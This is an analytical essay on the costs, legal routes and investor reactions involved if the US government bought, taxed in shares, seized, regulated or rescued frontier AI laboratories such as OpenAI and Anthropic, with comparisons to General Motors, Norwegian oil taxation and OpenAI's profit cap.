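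OpenAI is still private, but in early November investors put about $11 billion into it at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company had first wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Buying both laboratories would therefore cost about $2.75 trillion. In mid-2026, when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion, it would have cost about $1.8 trillion.

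The US federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so the purchase would equal nearly 40% of a year's spending. If the government borrowed the money at 4.5%, the interest would be about $124 billion a year, almost four times the first-year budget of a new leading laboratory.

The final price could be well above or below this. Buyers of listed companies usually pay a premium over the market price, and a premium of 30% would raise the bill to about $3.6 trillion. AI shares are also volatile, so a government that waited might pay several hundred billion dollars less or more. The Nasdaq index had fallen by more than 11% in the weeks before Anthropic joined it, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

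Even $2.75 trillion would not buy every frontier laboratory. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. To get either laboratory, the government would have to buy the parent company or persuade it to sell a division that shares its chips, data and staff.

The government also could not gain control of Anthropic by buying shares on the Nasdaq, because the founders' single Class F share carries a narrow majority of the general vote and the trust elects most of the board. The government would have to agree terms with the founders and the trust, or ask Congress to override them.

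After the purchase, the Treasury would have to cover the companies' losses. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Anthropic has promised its suppliers about $900 billion. Investors already allow for these losses and commitments when they price the shares, so adding them to the purchase price would count them twice, but the government would still need the cash as each payment fell due.

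Buying a laboratory would treat its staff generously, but it would also make it easier for them to leave. Nearly all of Anthropic's employees hold more than $1 million in shares, which the government would turn into cash. It could keep people for a while by paying for their unvested shares in instalments, as companies often do when they buy a rival. The researchers could still leave once the instalments ended, even though the public had paid a price that assumed they would stay.

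### A tax paid in shares

Sanders's plan would give the public half of each company without paying for it. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on June 18, as S. 4825. Its tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would therefore cover not only the laboratories but also chipmakers such as Nvidia and cloud companies such as Amazon.

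A "50% tax on stock" is ambiguous, but the text of the bill is precise. Immediately after the tax, the Treasury must hold half of all the company's shares, and every share it receives must be newly issued. If a company has N shares and issues x new ones, the Treasury's part is

x ÷ (N + x)

For this to equal one half, x must equal N, so the company has to double its share count. If it issued only N/2 new shares, the Treasury would hold N/2 out of 3N/2, or one third. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the bill, gives the same interpretation, with the example of a company with 100 shares having to create 100 more.

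For the old shareholders, this has the same effect as surrendering half their shares. Somebody who owned 10% of the company would own 5%, and the company would have received nothing for the new stock. Issuing new shares is more practical because the government does not have to trace every shareholder and collect from each one.

The Treasury would receive half of each class of share, and an independent commission would cast the Treasury's votes. With half of the votes, the commission could block a proposal but not pass one on its own. Read literally, the bill would make Anthropic issue a second Class F share, but two shares cannot each carry 50.1% of the votes, so officials or a court would have to decide how to divide the votes. The Treasury would also get half of Anthropic's Class T stock, which now lets the trust choose most of the directors.

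The company would pay Sanders's tax again whenever it issued shares, although he calls it a one-time levy. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it now public, raises $10 billion from new investors. It must give the Treasury as many shares as it sells. The company is then worth $110 billion, so the Treasury's half rises from $50 billion to $55 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion of stock, so the old private shareholders' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion, a loss equal to half the money raised. The same rule applies to shares issued to staff, so private shareholders would bear the whole cost of paying employees in stock. A company that burns cash as fast as OpenAI would have a strong reason to borrow rather than sell shares.

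The bill would give companies with other businesses 90 days to separate their AI operations. That deadline looks unworkable. AT&T took two years to give up its local telephone companies after agreeing to do so in January 1982, and Alphabet would have to divide data centres that run both Gemini and its search engine. The bill also says that no entity with any other business may hold an AI company. Taken literally, this would force out shareholders such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which were due to buy Anthropic shares privately at the time of its listing.

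The anti-inversion rule is meant to stop companies from escaping the tax by moving their legal home abroad. If a foreign company took over an American AI company, the law would still treat the merged company as American if the American company's former owners held more than half of it, or if its managers worked mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. An exception covers companies with substantial real business in their new home country. The rule would stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving only on paper, but it would not stop researchers from resigning and starting a laboratory in London. A new laboratory in California would owe the tax once its AI revenue passed $200 million.

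The sponsors' summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and that an annual dividend of 5% could pay every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of some 342 million people. But a $7 trillion fund that holds half of the taxed businesses implies that they are worth $14 trillion. In June, half of OpenAI and Anthropic together was worth about $0.9 trillion, enough for a 5% dividend of about $130 per person. At November's prices, the dividend would be about $200. Most of the $7 trillion must therefore come from chipmakers and cloud companies, and the estimate depends on their shares keeping their value after the government announces that it is taking half of them.

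The fund would also have trouble raising the cash. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's market value each year, but no payment may require the fund to sell shares. Anthropic doesn't expect to pay dividends, and most large technology companies pay small ones. If the taxed companies paid out 0.5% of their value a year, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person. The commission could choose to sell shares to make up the difference, but selling 5% of them every year would reduce its stake in the companies from half to about 30% after ten years. The alternative is to press the companies for bigger dividends, which would leave them less money for research.

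Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would lose nothing if the bubble burst. He is right that the government would not have paid for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would lose income, and so would any school or hospital that Congress funded from them.

A court would probably have to decide whether the bill's levy is a tax. Courts do not normally treat even high taxes as takings of property, but they have left open the possibility that a levy could be so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on companies concentrated in California and Washington. The bill calls its levy an excise on AI activity, perhaps to avoid that requirement. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Congress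 may tax wealth without apportioning the tax.

The question may never reach the courts. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. As of August, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed Sanders as the bill's only sponsor and showed no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee. Democrats made large gains in the November elections, which made AI investors fear more scrutiny, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). But every unpassed bill lapses when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his, and it would presumably need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

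### A voluntary stake

Trump has shown interest in a much smaller transfer. In June 2026 he confirmed that his administration had talked with OpenAI about a government stake in the company, and said it "could be a beautiful thing". Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had first suggested the idea more than a year before. The Financial Times then put the figure at 5% (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). The talks were at an early stage and might lead to similar stakes in other AI developers.

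At the valuations of the time, 5% of OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion and 5% of Anthropic $48.25 billion. By late November the stakes were worth $62.5 billion and $75 billion. These are large gifts, but a fund that paid out 5% of the November total every year would give each American only about $20. Sanders contrasted his bill with this kind of offer, which he suspects is meant to buy off the public.

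It is unclear what came of the talks. The White House accord of September 29 dealt with safety controls and auditors, not shares. Nairametrics lists a group from the United Arab Emirates among the investors in OpenAI's November round, but not the US government. Anthropic has set aside a similar stake, 5% of its shares, for a public benefit fund rather than the state.

Deutscher notes that the government may need an act of Congress to take the shares. A federal agency generally cannot accept a gift without legal authority, and Congress would want to decide who votes the stock and spends the income. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, cites DeHaven's point that the president cannot create a sovereign wealth fund by executive order. Trump's February 2025 order called for such a fund but did not create one.

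The gift may also not be entirely voluntary. On July 1, the day before the Financial Times report, the Commerce Department lifted export controls it had imposed on one of Anthropic's models. If the government can restrict a company's product in this way, the company has a reason to give the government shares even if nobody asks. Officials could also attach a golden share, like the one that lets the White House veto plant closures at U.S. Steel, which would give them much more control than 5% of the votes.

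A small gift of shares to the public does the least damage to the laboratory. The staff keep nearly all of their equity, the company keeps its contracts, and the staff have little reason to leave. If they left anyway, the public would lose no money, because it paid nothing for its shares. However, the public would have almost no influence over what the laboratory does.

### Seizing a laboratory

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually measure this by the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Seizing a laboratory would spare the government the takeover premium and the need to persuade each owner to sell, but Anthropic would still cost over a trillion dollars at November's prices.

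The government could take less than the whole company, such as a copy of a model's weights or temporary control of the business. It would probably still have to pay for the weights, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Temporary control can also be expensive. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and its ordinary customers went elsewhere. The Supreme Court ruled in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) that the owner could claim for the loss of those customers as well as rent for the building. A government that ran Anthropic for a year and drove away its business customers might face a similar but far larger claim.

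The president cannot order such a seizure alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman told his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Black, writing for the Court, found no statute or constitutional power that authorised the seizure. Justice Jackson wrote a separate opinion, which later courts have relied on more. He argued that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress is opposed. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes and had declined, so Truman's power was at its weakest.

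A president who wanted a laboratory would therefore look for a statute. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953. The remaining provisions let the president put government orders ahead of commercial ones, allocate materials and gather information. The Cairo Review notes that the 2023 executive order on AI used the Act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. An older law, the Selective Service Act of 1948, still lets the president take over a plant, with fair compensation, if its owner refuses an order for the armed forces. Its drafters had factories and mines in mind, so a court would have to decide whether it covers software or a data centre that the laboratory doesn't own.

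The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War in early 2026 came close to testing these powers. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified work but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change those terms, then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which discourages or bars the use of its products in defence work. jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, says it remains unclear how the Act could have applied. Ordering a steelmaker to serve the Army first is a familiar use of the Act, but it is much harder to fit within it an order for a laboratory to train a model it does not make, without the refusals built into its existing one. The company might also argue that such an order compelled its speech.

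The designation is a sign of weakness as much as strength, because it punished Anthropic as a supplier without giving the department the model it wanted.

jhallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, has sketched what might happen if the government pressed on and won. It first obtains an existing model, which falls behind the frontier within months. It then forces the company to produce a version without the refusals. Staff comply but stop working late, and a few senior researchers resign. Their teams have to reorganise, investors worry that the state will take more, and the company can no longer raise the money to pay for the compute it has promised to buy. The government steps in with loans and demands board seats. By then it controls a company that has lost the lead.

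jhallard presents this as a thought experiment. It assumes that most employees would dislike the government's demands, which might not hold in a war they supported. But the laboratories do depend on their staff, whom a government cannot requisition as it can a building, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. The state could keep the leased computers more easily, by taking over the leases or ordering the cloud companies to keep supplying the laboratory. Compulsion would probably work better for obtaining a finished model in an emergency than for making the next one.

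### Control without ownership

Because seizure is expensive and legally difficult, a government may prefer to collect control rights one at a time. This is the argument for expecting soft nationalisation:

1. The government cares most about particular powers, such as military access to the best models, control over dangerous cyber capabilities and keeping the technology from rivals.
2. It can get these powers through contracts, licences, security rules, inspections and seats on boards.
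3. A full takeover would be costly, provoke lawsuits and might slow American companies down.
4. It will therefore combine the lesser measures and turn to a takeover only as a last resort.

Constitutional law also gives a state a financial reason to regulate a laboratory instead of taking ownership. A state would owe over a trillion dollars for taking Anthropic's shares, but might owe nothing for taking the power to approve its releases. When a regulation only reduces the value of property, courts apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) and weigh the regulation's economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Owners usually lose unless the regulation destroys nearly all of the property's value.

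Events in 2026 mostly fit the argument. The Cairo Review describes a temporary, government-directed restriction on Fable 5, the publicly available version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models, had reportedly alerted the officials. Leased compute makes a laboratory a poor purchase, but it also makes the laboratory easier to control, because the state can work through the cloud provider.

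The Cairo Review predicts that this control would grow in stages. The government would first demand reports and tests so that it could see what the laboratories were doing. It would then require its permission for some training runs and releases. Finally, it would bring laboratories into classified work, direct part of their capacity and give them priority for chips and power. The companies would end up like large weapons manufacturers, privately owned but dependent on the state. A takeover would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis struck, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a model that could discover and carry out major cyberattacks on its own.

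The third premise is the weakest, because legal and financial objections that seem decisive in an ordinary year might count for little if the government came to believe that a laboratory was close to building something that could decide a war or escape human control. Congress could pass the missing statute in a week and leave the courts to settle the price later. The prediction is therefore much more convincing if AI progresses gradually than if there is a sudden shock.

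Despite its name, soft nationalisation also leaves the income with shareholders. In the Fable 5 case it provided little democratic control, because voters could not easily tell who had made the decision or whether it was sound. According to the Cairo Review, companies, intelligence agencies and the White House appear to have improvised the decision, and much of the evidence is classified or disputed.

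Staff have less reason to leave than after a seizure, since they keep the same shares and employer. Classified projects may still drive some away. If they go, the government keeps its permissions and inspection rights, but the company they apply to is weaker.

### Rescue after a crash

A company costs least to acquire after its shareholders have lost their money. Schneier and Sanders propose splitting OpenAI and Anthropic each in two, but only if they fail in the markets. A national laboratory would develop the models under congressional oversight. Local or regional utilities, like those for water and electricity, would take over the computing and serve the whole country under strict rules on what they charge. Staff would receive civil-service pay, and the plan offers no generous settlement for executives or investors.

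When the paper came out in August 2026, SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply since its listing and Nvidia's were sliding. Three months later Anthropic held the largest stock-market debut on record and sold its shares at a higher price than it had expected. OpenAI raised a smaller round than it wanted. Investors were still willing to fund both companies, but they were clearly more nervous than in the spring.

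The best American precedent is General Motors, which filed for bankruptcy with the government's support on June 1, 2009. A new company, financed mainly by the US Treasury, bought the factories and brands worth keeping and left most of the old debts behind. The business was out of bankruptcy in 40 days. The Treasury put in about $50 billion and received 61% of the shares. Most of the rest went to a health fund for retired workers, the governments of Canada and Ontario, and the old bondholders, while the old shareholders got nothing.

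The rescue saved the company but did little to test democratic ownership. The Obama administration forced out the chief executive and helped choose a new board, then promised to stay out of daily management. It wanted to sell as soon as it could, and the Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, having recovered about $39 billion. Schneier and Sanders instead want permanent ownership, with public goals built into the work.

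The US government would need new legal authority to repeat the carmakers' rescue. In December 2008, the Senate blocked a bill to lend to the carmakers, so President Bush used a $700 billion fund that Congress had created for financial institutions. The power to make new commitments from that fund ended in 2010. Sanders's bill would also bar its proposed wealth fund from supporting a failing AI company, although Congress could still find the money elsewhere.

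Bankruptcy would make the compute contracts easier to escape. A bankrupt company can generally keep the leases it wants and reject the others, leaving their owners to claim losses alongside other creditors. General Motors dropped unwanted contracts and dealers this way. A rescued Anthropic could shed much of its $900 billion of commitments, and in a crash it could probably rent chips cheaply. The loss would fall on suppliers such as Amazon and Google, and on anyone who had lent money to build the data centres, so officials might come under pressure to honour the contracts.

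The proposed utilities are harder to set up than the national laboratories. General Motors owned its factories, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their data centres, so splitting the companies would give the utilities some contracts and few machines. The government would have to buy data centres from their owners in a separate and perhaps larger purchase.

A public owner would also have to cover running costs. OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to more than $40 billion a year, which exceeds the whole budget of the new leading laboratory. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The owner would have to decide whether American taxpayers should fund the service for the remaining billion or so, many of whom live abroad. Limiting the free service would save money but would also remove much of the benefit that Schneier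 and Sanders want to preserve.

A crash would wipe out the unvested shares that now give staff a reason to stay. Carworkers in 2009 had few other places to go. AI researchers would have fewer offers than before the crash, but Alphabet and Meta could still pay for them out of advertising revenue. Schneier and Sanders accept that employees who dislike civil-service pay can go elsewhere. That is reasonable for a water company, but a laboratory that is supposed to stay at the frontier could lose the people the rescue was meant to keep.

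They argue that the leading models are close to being commodities and that free ones are only a few months behind. If so, that is another reason to hesitate, because a government could let the companies fail, hire some of their staff and run a following laboratory on open-weight models for about $2 billion a year. A rescue makes more sense if the best models are well ahead of the free ones, but the companies are then less likely to need one.

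## Why private investors would resist, and when they would not

The owners of OpenAI and Anthropic would lose half of their stock under Sanders's tax, 5% under Altman's reported plan, and nothing on paper if the government bought them out at the market price. Their resistance would depend on how much they lost and what else they get from the company. A fund that plans to sell its shares in a few years has little use for control, but a founder may care about control more than money.

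### Who stands to lose

Financial investors have the simplest interest. The fund managers Coatue and T. Rowe Price were among those who invested in OpenAI in November 2026, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. A levy on shares would reduce their income in proportion to their holdings. They have few control rights to lose, because the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit from which the company grew, appoints every director and can replace any of them, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But they would still care who took over the power to appoint directors. A public owner might keep a model off the market or serve schools at a loss, and the other shareholders would bear part of the cost even if they kept all their shares.

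Suppliers of chips and cloud computing can earn money from a laboratory through both their shares in it and their sales to it. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI and Nvidia committed $30 billion, Nairametrics reports. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake that OpenAI valued at about $135 billion. At that valuation, a 50% levy would have cost Microsoft about $67 billion, but Microsoft would have kept its sales to OpenAI. Amazon expects at least $110 billion from Anthropic under their computing contract, which may matter to Amazon as much as its shares do. Suppliers would therefore worry about a public owner that trained fewer models, but they might welcome one that paid reliably, since their biggest customers are losing money.

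Founders with extra votes have the most control to lose. Anthropic's founders hold a narrow majority of the general vote through a single share that carries no income, so a levy on income would not affect that share. If a state took half of the votes, the founders would lose their majority, and no payment would restore their say over the company's direction. They would probably oppose public ownership of voting shares even at a generous price.

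Staff are the least diversified of the four groups. A pension fund with 1% of its money in Anthropic would lose 0.5% of its assets under a 50% levy, while an employee with nearly all her savings in the company would lose nearly half of them. About two thirds of pay at Anthropic is stock, so a levy that also halved the value of new awards would cut pay by about a third unless the company made up the difference. Employees have little formal control, but they can leave, so a government could probably withstand opposition from fund managers more easily than opposition from researchers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board took him back within days.

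### What a risky investment has to pay

Suppose that a project succeeds with probability p and is worthless otherwise. Investors want an average return of r a year, counting the failures, and expect to wait T years. Each dollar they put in must then pay, if the project succeeds,

payout = (1 + r)^T ÷ p

If a project has a 10% chance of success and investors require a return of 20% a year for five years, a success must pay about 25 times the stake (1.2^5 ÷ 0.1). An investor who backed ten such projects would, on average, lose everything on nine of them and earn 20% a year overall, even though the payout looks like greed to anyone who sees only the project that succeeded.

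A government might offer investors the kind of return that regulators allow a water company, say 10% a year. Over five years, that would return 1.6 times the original investment, which is reasonable when the risk of failure is very low. But on a project with a 10% chance of success, the same terms would return an average of only 16 cents per dollar invested. Investors would need a 62% chance of success just to break even on average.

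Private investors would accept these terms only if the state promised to pay the 1.6 times return whether or not the project succeeded. They would then carry no project risk and would in effect be making the state an expensive loan. If the government can borrow at 4.5%, it repays about $1.25 billion after five years for each $1 billion it borrows. Raising the same amount from guaranteed investors would cost it $1.61 billion. The extra $360 million buys very little, because investors who can't lose have no reason to check whether the project is any good.

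The required payout of 25 times the stake suits a new laboratory much better than an established one. An investor who bought OpenAI shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion can't have expected them to rise 25 times, since the company would then be worth $31 trillion, nearly as much as the United States produces in a year. If the chance of success is 80%, the required payout falls to 3.1 times the stake. Investors in a mature laboratory could therefore accept a profit cap that would have deterred its first backers, though not one as low as 1.6 times the stake.

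### Why investors would doubt a promise

Investors worry about what a government might do later, as well as about existing laws. A government that wants them to pay for a laboratory gains by promising to leave their shares alone. Once the laboratory has succeeded and the investors cannot take their money back, the government can gain by breaking that promise. Investors can see this from the start, so they discount the promise even if the ministers who make it are sincere, because a later government may not feel bound by it. The economist Raymond Vernon described the same problem in mining and oil in 1971. He called it the "obsolescing bargain", since a foreign company's terms tended to get worse after it had sunk its money into a mine.

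The chance that investors assign to such a taking is the expropriation risk. If they think the state will take half of a successful project with probability q, they expect to lose q ÷ 2 of the proceeds. For the project with a 10% chance of success, the effect is as follows:

| Chance of a 50% levy after success | Expected loss of proceeds | Expected yearly return if success pays 25 times | Payout before the levy that restores 20% a year |
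|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 25 times |
| 10% | 5% | 18.8% | 26 times |
| 25% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 28 times |
| 50% | 25% | 13.3% | 33 times |
| 75% | 37.5% | 9.2% | 40 times |
| 100% | 50% | 4.5% | 50 times |

If a levy were certain, investors would be accepting a 90% chance of losing everything for an average return about equal to a government bond's. A 10% chance of a levy would matter much less, because the expected loss would be small compared with the other uncertainties of the business.

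Even on the table's figures, a threatened laboratory could still raise money, because new investors can protect themselves by paying less for their shares. To raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would sell 1.6% of itself. If everybody expected a 50% levy and the valuation halved, it would have to sell 3.2%, which would be unwelcome but manageable. The founders, staff and earlier investors would bear the loss, because they bought or earned their shares before the threat appeared. New laboratories and projects that were only just worth doing would lose funding first.

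A government can make its promise more believable by writing compensation into contracts with the company or by keeping its word for decades. But the Fifth Amendment protects owners much less against a tax than against a seizure, and one Congress can't forbid the next to raise taxes. Reputation works only while the government still needs new investment. Investors' shares would be worth the most if a laboratory built a system so capable that the country no longer needed private money for AI. The government would then have little to lose by breaking its word, so investors have reason to trust its promise least in that case.

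### A state that pays its share of the costs

The main reply to investors is that the state can take half of the proceeds without lowering their rate of return, provided it also pays half of the costs. Economists call this a cash-flow tax, or sometimes a Brown tax after E. Cary Brown, who analysed it in 1948. If the project costs I and pays R when it succeeds, and the state's share is t, the investor puts in (1 − t)I and receives (1 − t)R. The factor (1 − t) cancels out, so the rate of return does not change.

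Take a project that costs $10 billion and has a 10% chance of paying $249 billion after five years:

| | No state share | State pays half and takes half | State pays nothing and takes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private money put in | $10 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Private proceeds after success | $249 billion | $124 billion | $124 billion |
| Expected private return per year | 20% | 20% | 4.5% |
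| Public money lost after failure | Nothing | $5 billion | Nothing |

The right-hand column represents a levy like Sanders's, if investors anticipate it. The difference between this levy and a cash-flow tax matters most for projects that are only moderately profitable. A training run that costs $10 billion and should bring in $15 billion is worth doing. Under a levy that contributes nothing to the cost, the private owners would pay $10 billion to receive $7.5 billion, so they would cancel it. Under a cash-flow tax, they would pay $5 billion to receive $7.5 billion, so they would go ahead.

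Investors can still be worse off at an unchanged rate of return, because they earn it on half as much money. Their profit in dollars halves unless they can find another project as good. A fund manager may have one, but a founder with a single brilliant idea probably does not. The public also has to accept the risks of a venture investor. In the example it loses $5 billion nine times out of ten, and a minister would have to defend each loss to a parliament that had not yet seen a success.

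Norway has run something close to this system for its oil industry. According to Norwegian Petroleum's official guide, *The petroleum tax system*, oil companies pay the ordinary company tax of 22% and a special tax of 71.8%. They deduct the ordinary tax before calculating the special one, so the tax on an extra 100 kroner of profit is 22 + 0.718 × 78, or 78 kroner. Since 2022, companies have been able to deduct the full amount of an investment from the special tax base in the year they make it. If this leaves them with a loss, the state pays them the special tax value of that loss the following year. Under the Norwegian government's *The Petroleum Taxation Act*, a company that closes its Norwegian oil business can also claim the tax value of any remaining losses. The state therefore takes 78% of the profit but also carries most of the cost. The aim is for any project that is profitable before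 tax to remain profitable after it.

Norway's second instrument comes even closer to public ownership. In 1985 the state became a direct partner in many oil and gas licences. It pays its share of the investment and running costs and receives the same share of the revenue. Kvadsheim writes in *Petoro is more than a tax* that finance officials might describe this as a kind of tax, but that it also gives the state votes. Petoro, the state company that manages the stakes, has just over 70 employees. It operates no fields but votes on the decisions of the companies that do. The state held 73% of the Gullfaks field between 1985 and 2001.

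Neither arrangement drove the companies away, and both raised a lot of money. Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* puts expected revenue for 2025 at 373 billion kroner from taxes and 239 billion from the direct share. In August 2026 the state's licence holdings were worth 1.41 trillion kroner, or $150 billion, according to Offshore Engineer's *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b*. Norway has also earned some trust. Wood Mackenzie's *Norway upstream fiscal summary* notes that the combined rate has stayed at 78% since 1992, and when oil prices collapsed in 2020, parliament gave the companies extra deductions so that they would keep investing. But Norway had not yet earned that trust in June 1975, when it passed the law behind its special tax. Companies had already found its oil and begun to pump it, and the world price had roughly quadrupled, which is the sequence that investors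 in AI fear.

A private company and the state may want different things even when they share every cost. Kvadsheim cites a 2018 estimate that oil companies required returns of 13–14% a year, while the state used 7%. A payment of $1 billion in ten years is worth about $510 million today at 7%, but only about $280 million at 13.5%. The higher rate gives oil companies a reason to delay the expense of closing old fields. In a jointly owned laboratory, the private partners would probably press for an early release, while the state could wait longer. This is one reason the public might want votes and the investors would resist sharing them.

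Three features of AI would make Norway's system harder to copy. The first is that AI laboratories can expand abroad. A company that wants Norwegian oil has to accept Norwegian tax because the oil field can't move, but a laboratory can hire its next researchers and lease its next data centre in another country. Even a neutral tax gives it a reason to do so if the other country takes a smaller share of the profit.

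Costs are also harder to check when a supplier owns part of its customer. Suppose Amazon sells computing to a laboratory in which it holds shares, and the state pays half of the laboratory's costs and takes half of its profit. Amazon could overcharge for the computing and so move profit from the laboratory to its own cloud division, whose profit the state doesn't share. Norway faces the same problem when oil companies sell to their own affiliates, so a council sets the price used for tax. Crude oil has a world market price for comparison, but a ten-year contract for chips that nobody has built yet is much harder to price.

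The Treasury would also have to pay early. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 50% cash-flow tax would have required the Treasury to pay the company about $5.5 billion for that quarter, more than two and a half times the annual budget of a public laboratory that follows the frontier.

The cash-flow tax does not solve the commitment problem either. A government could pay half the costs while the laboratory was losing money and raise its share to Norway's 78% once the laboratory succeeded. The investors in the example would then have put in $5 billion for a 10% chance of $55 billion, an expected return of less than 2% a year.

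### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI tried limiting investors' profits by setting up a company controlled by its nonprofit and capping the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). Anything above that would go to the nonprofit, which was supposed to use it for everybody's benefit. Employees' returns were capped too. This was a private arrangement, but a public owner would also have to ask how much of the profit from an enormous success investors would give up in advance.

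OpenAI's first investors gave up little by accepting a cap of 100 times their stake. If they wanted 20% a year for ten years, they needed an average payout of 6.2 times their money, so the capped payout was enough if they put the chance of full success above about 6%. Later investors had to accept a lower cap. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new money. With a cap of nine times the stake, the same 20% annual return required a chance of success of at least 28% over five years, or 69% over ten. The same post cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. Such a rule would have protected investors from losing out merely because success took longer than they had hoped.

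Investors still wanted OpenAI to remove the cap on their returns. In October 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion after promising them that it would do so within two years, according to a Reuters report relayed in ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*. That December OpenAI (2024) wrote that, at the scale of capital it now needed, investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI raised another $40 billion in March 2025, $30 billion of it from SoftBank, but the total could shrink by up to $10 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year, NBC Los Angeles reported in *OpenAI closes $40 billion funding round, largest private tech deal on record*. Keeping the old structure therefore put up to a quarter of the money at risk, but investors were apparently willing to provide the rest.

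Altman gave a different reason for the change in a letter that OpenAI (2025) published in May. He argued that the cap had made sense when it seemed that one project might dominate AI, but not in a world with many good companies. The two explanations are compatible, because if investors can buy uncapped shares in Anthropic or xAI, a company that caps returns on its shares will find it harder to raise money. A legal cap on every laboratory in the country would not have this weakness, although investors could still put their money into other industries or countries.

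OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. It removed the cap on investors' returns and gave the nonprofit 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Under OpenAI's original plan, the new company would have run itself and the nonprofit would have done charitable work. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the nonprofit kept its power to appoint the board. Investors therefore got the income terms they wanted but settled for less control. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that SoftBank's full $30 billion investment still went ahead.

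That is useful evidence for anyone who wants the public to hold votes, but it is limited. The nonprofit's directors included Altman, and nearly all of them also sat on the company's board. Investors may have expected these directors to protect the value of the shares, but they would have less reason to expect that of a minister or an elected commission.

Part of the cap survived as a warrant, which gives the nonprofit the right to receive more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time, so if the number of shares stayed the same, the warrant would pay out only above about $5 trillion. Investors give up nothing if the company fails or has only ordinary success. A government could ask for the same kind of claim, which would deter much less investment than a levy on every dollar. However, OpenAI's investors accepted the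 warrant as part of a deal that removed a stricter limit, and they might be less willing to accept a new claim.

### What market prices can tell

Supporters of public stakes often point to the US government's 10% stake in Intel. It cost $8.9 billion in August 2025 and was worth $67 billion, more than seven times as much, by early July 2026, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*. Trump has argued that his involvement helped lift the shares, Asianet Newsable notes.

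The other shareholders did well, but this is weak evidence of how investors would react to public ownership of a laboratory. The government paid Intel for its shares, though mostly with grant money it had already awarded but not yet paid out, and it took no seat on the board. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel a month later, and demand for chips boomed over the following year. A fair test would isolate the government's effect on the share price, for instance by comparing Intel with similar chipmakers in the few days around the announcement. Even if Intel did better in that test, the reason might only be that investors expected favours from Washington. Intel is also a single company that was struggling when the government chose it, whereas a levy would fall on companies that were already doing well.

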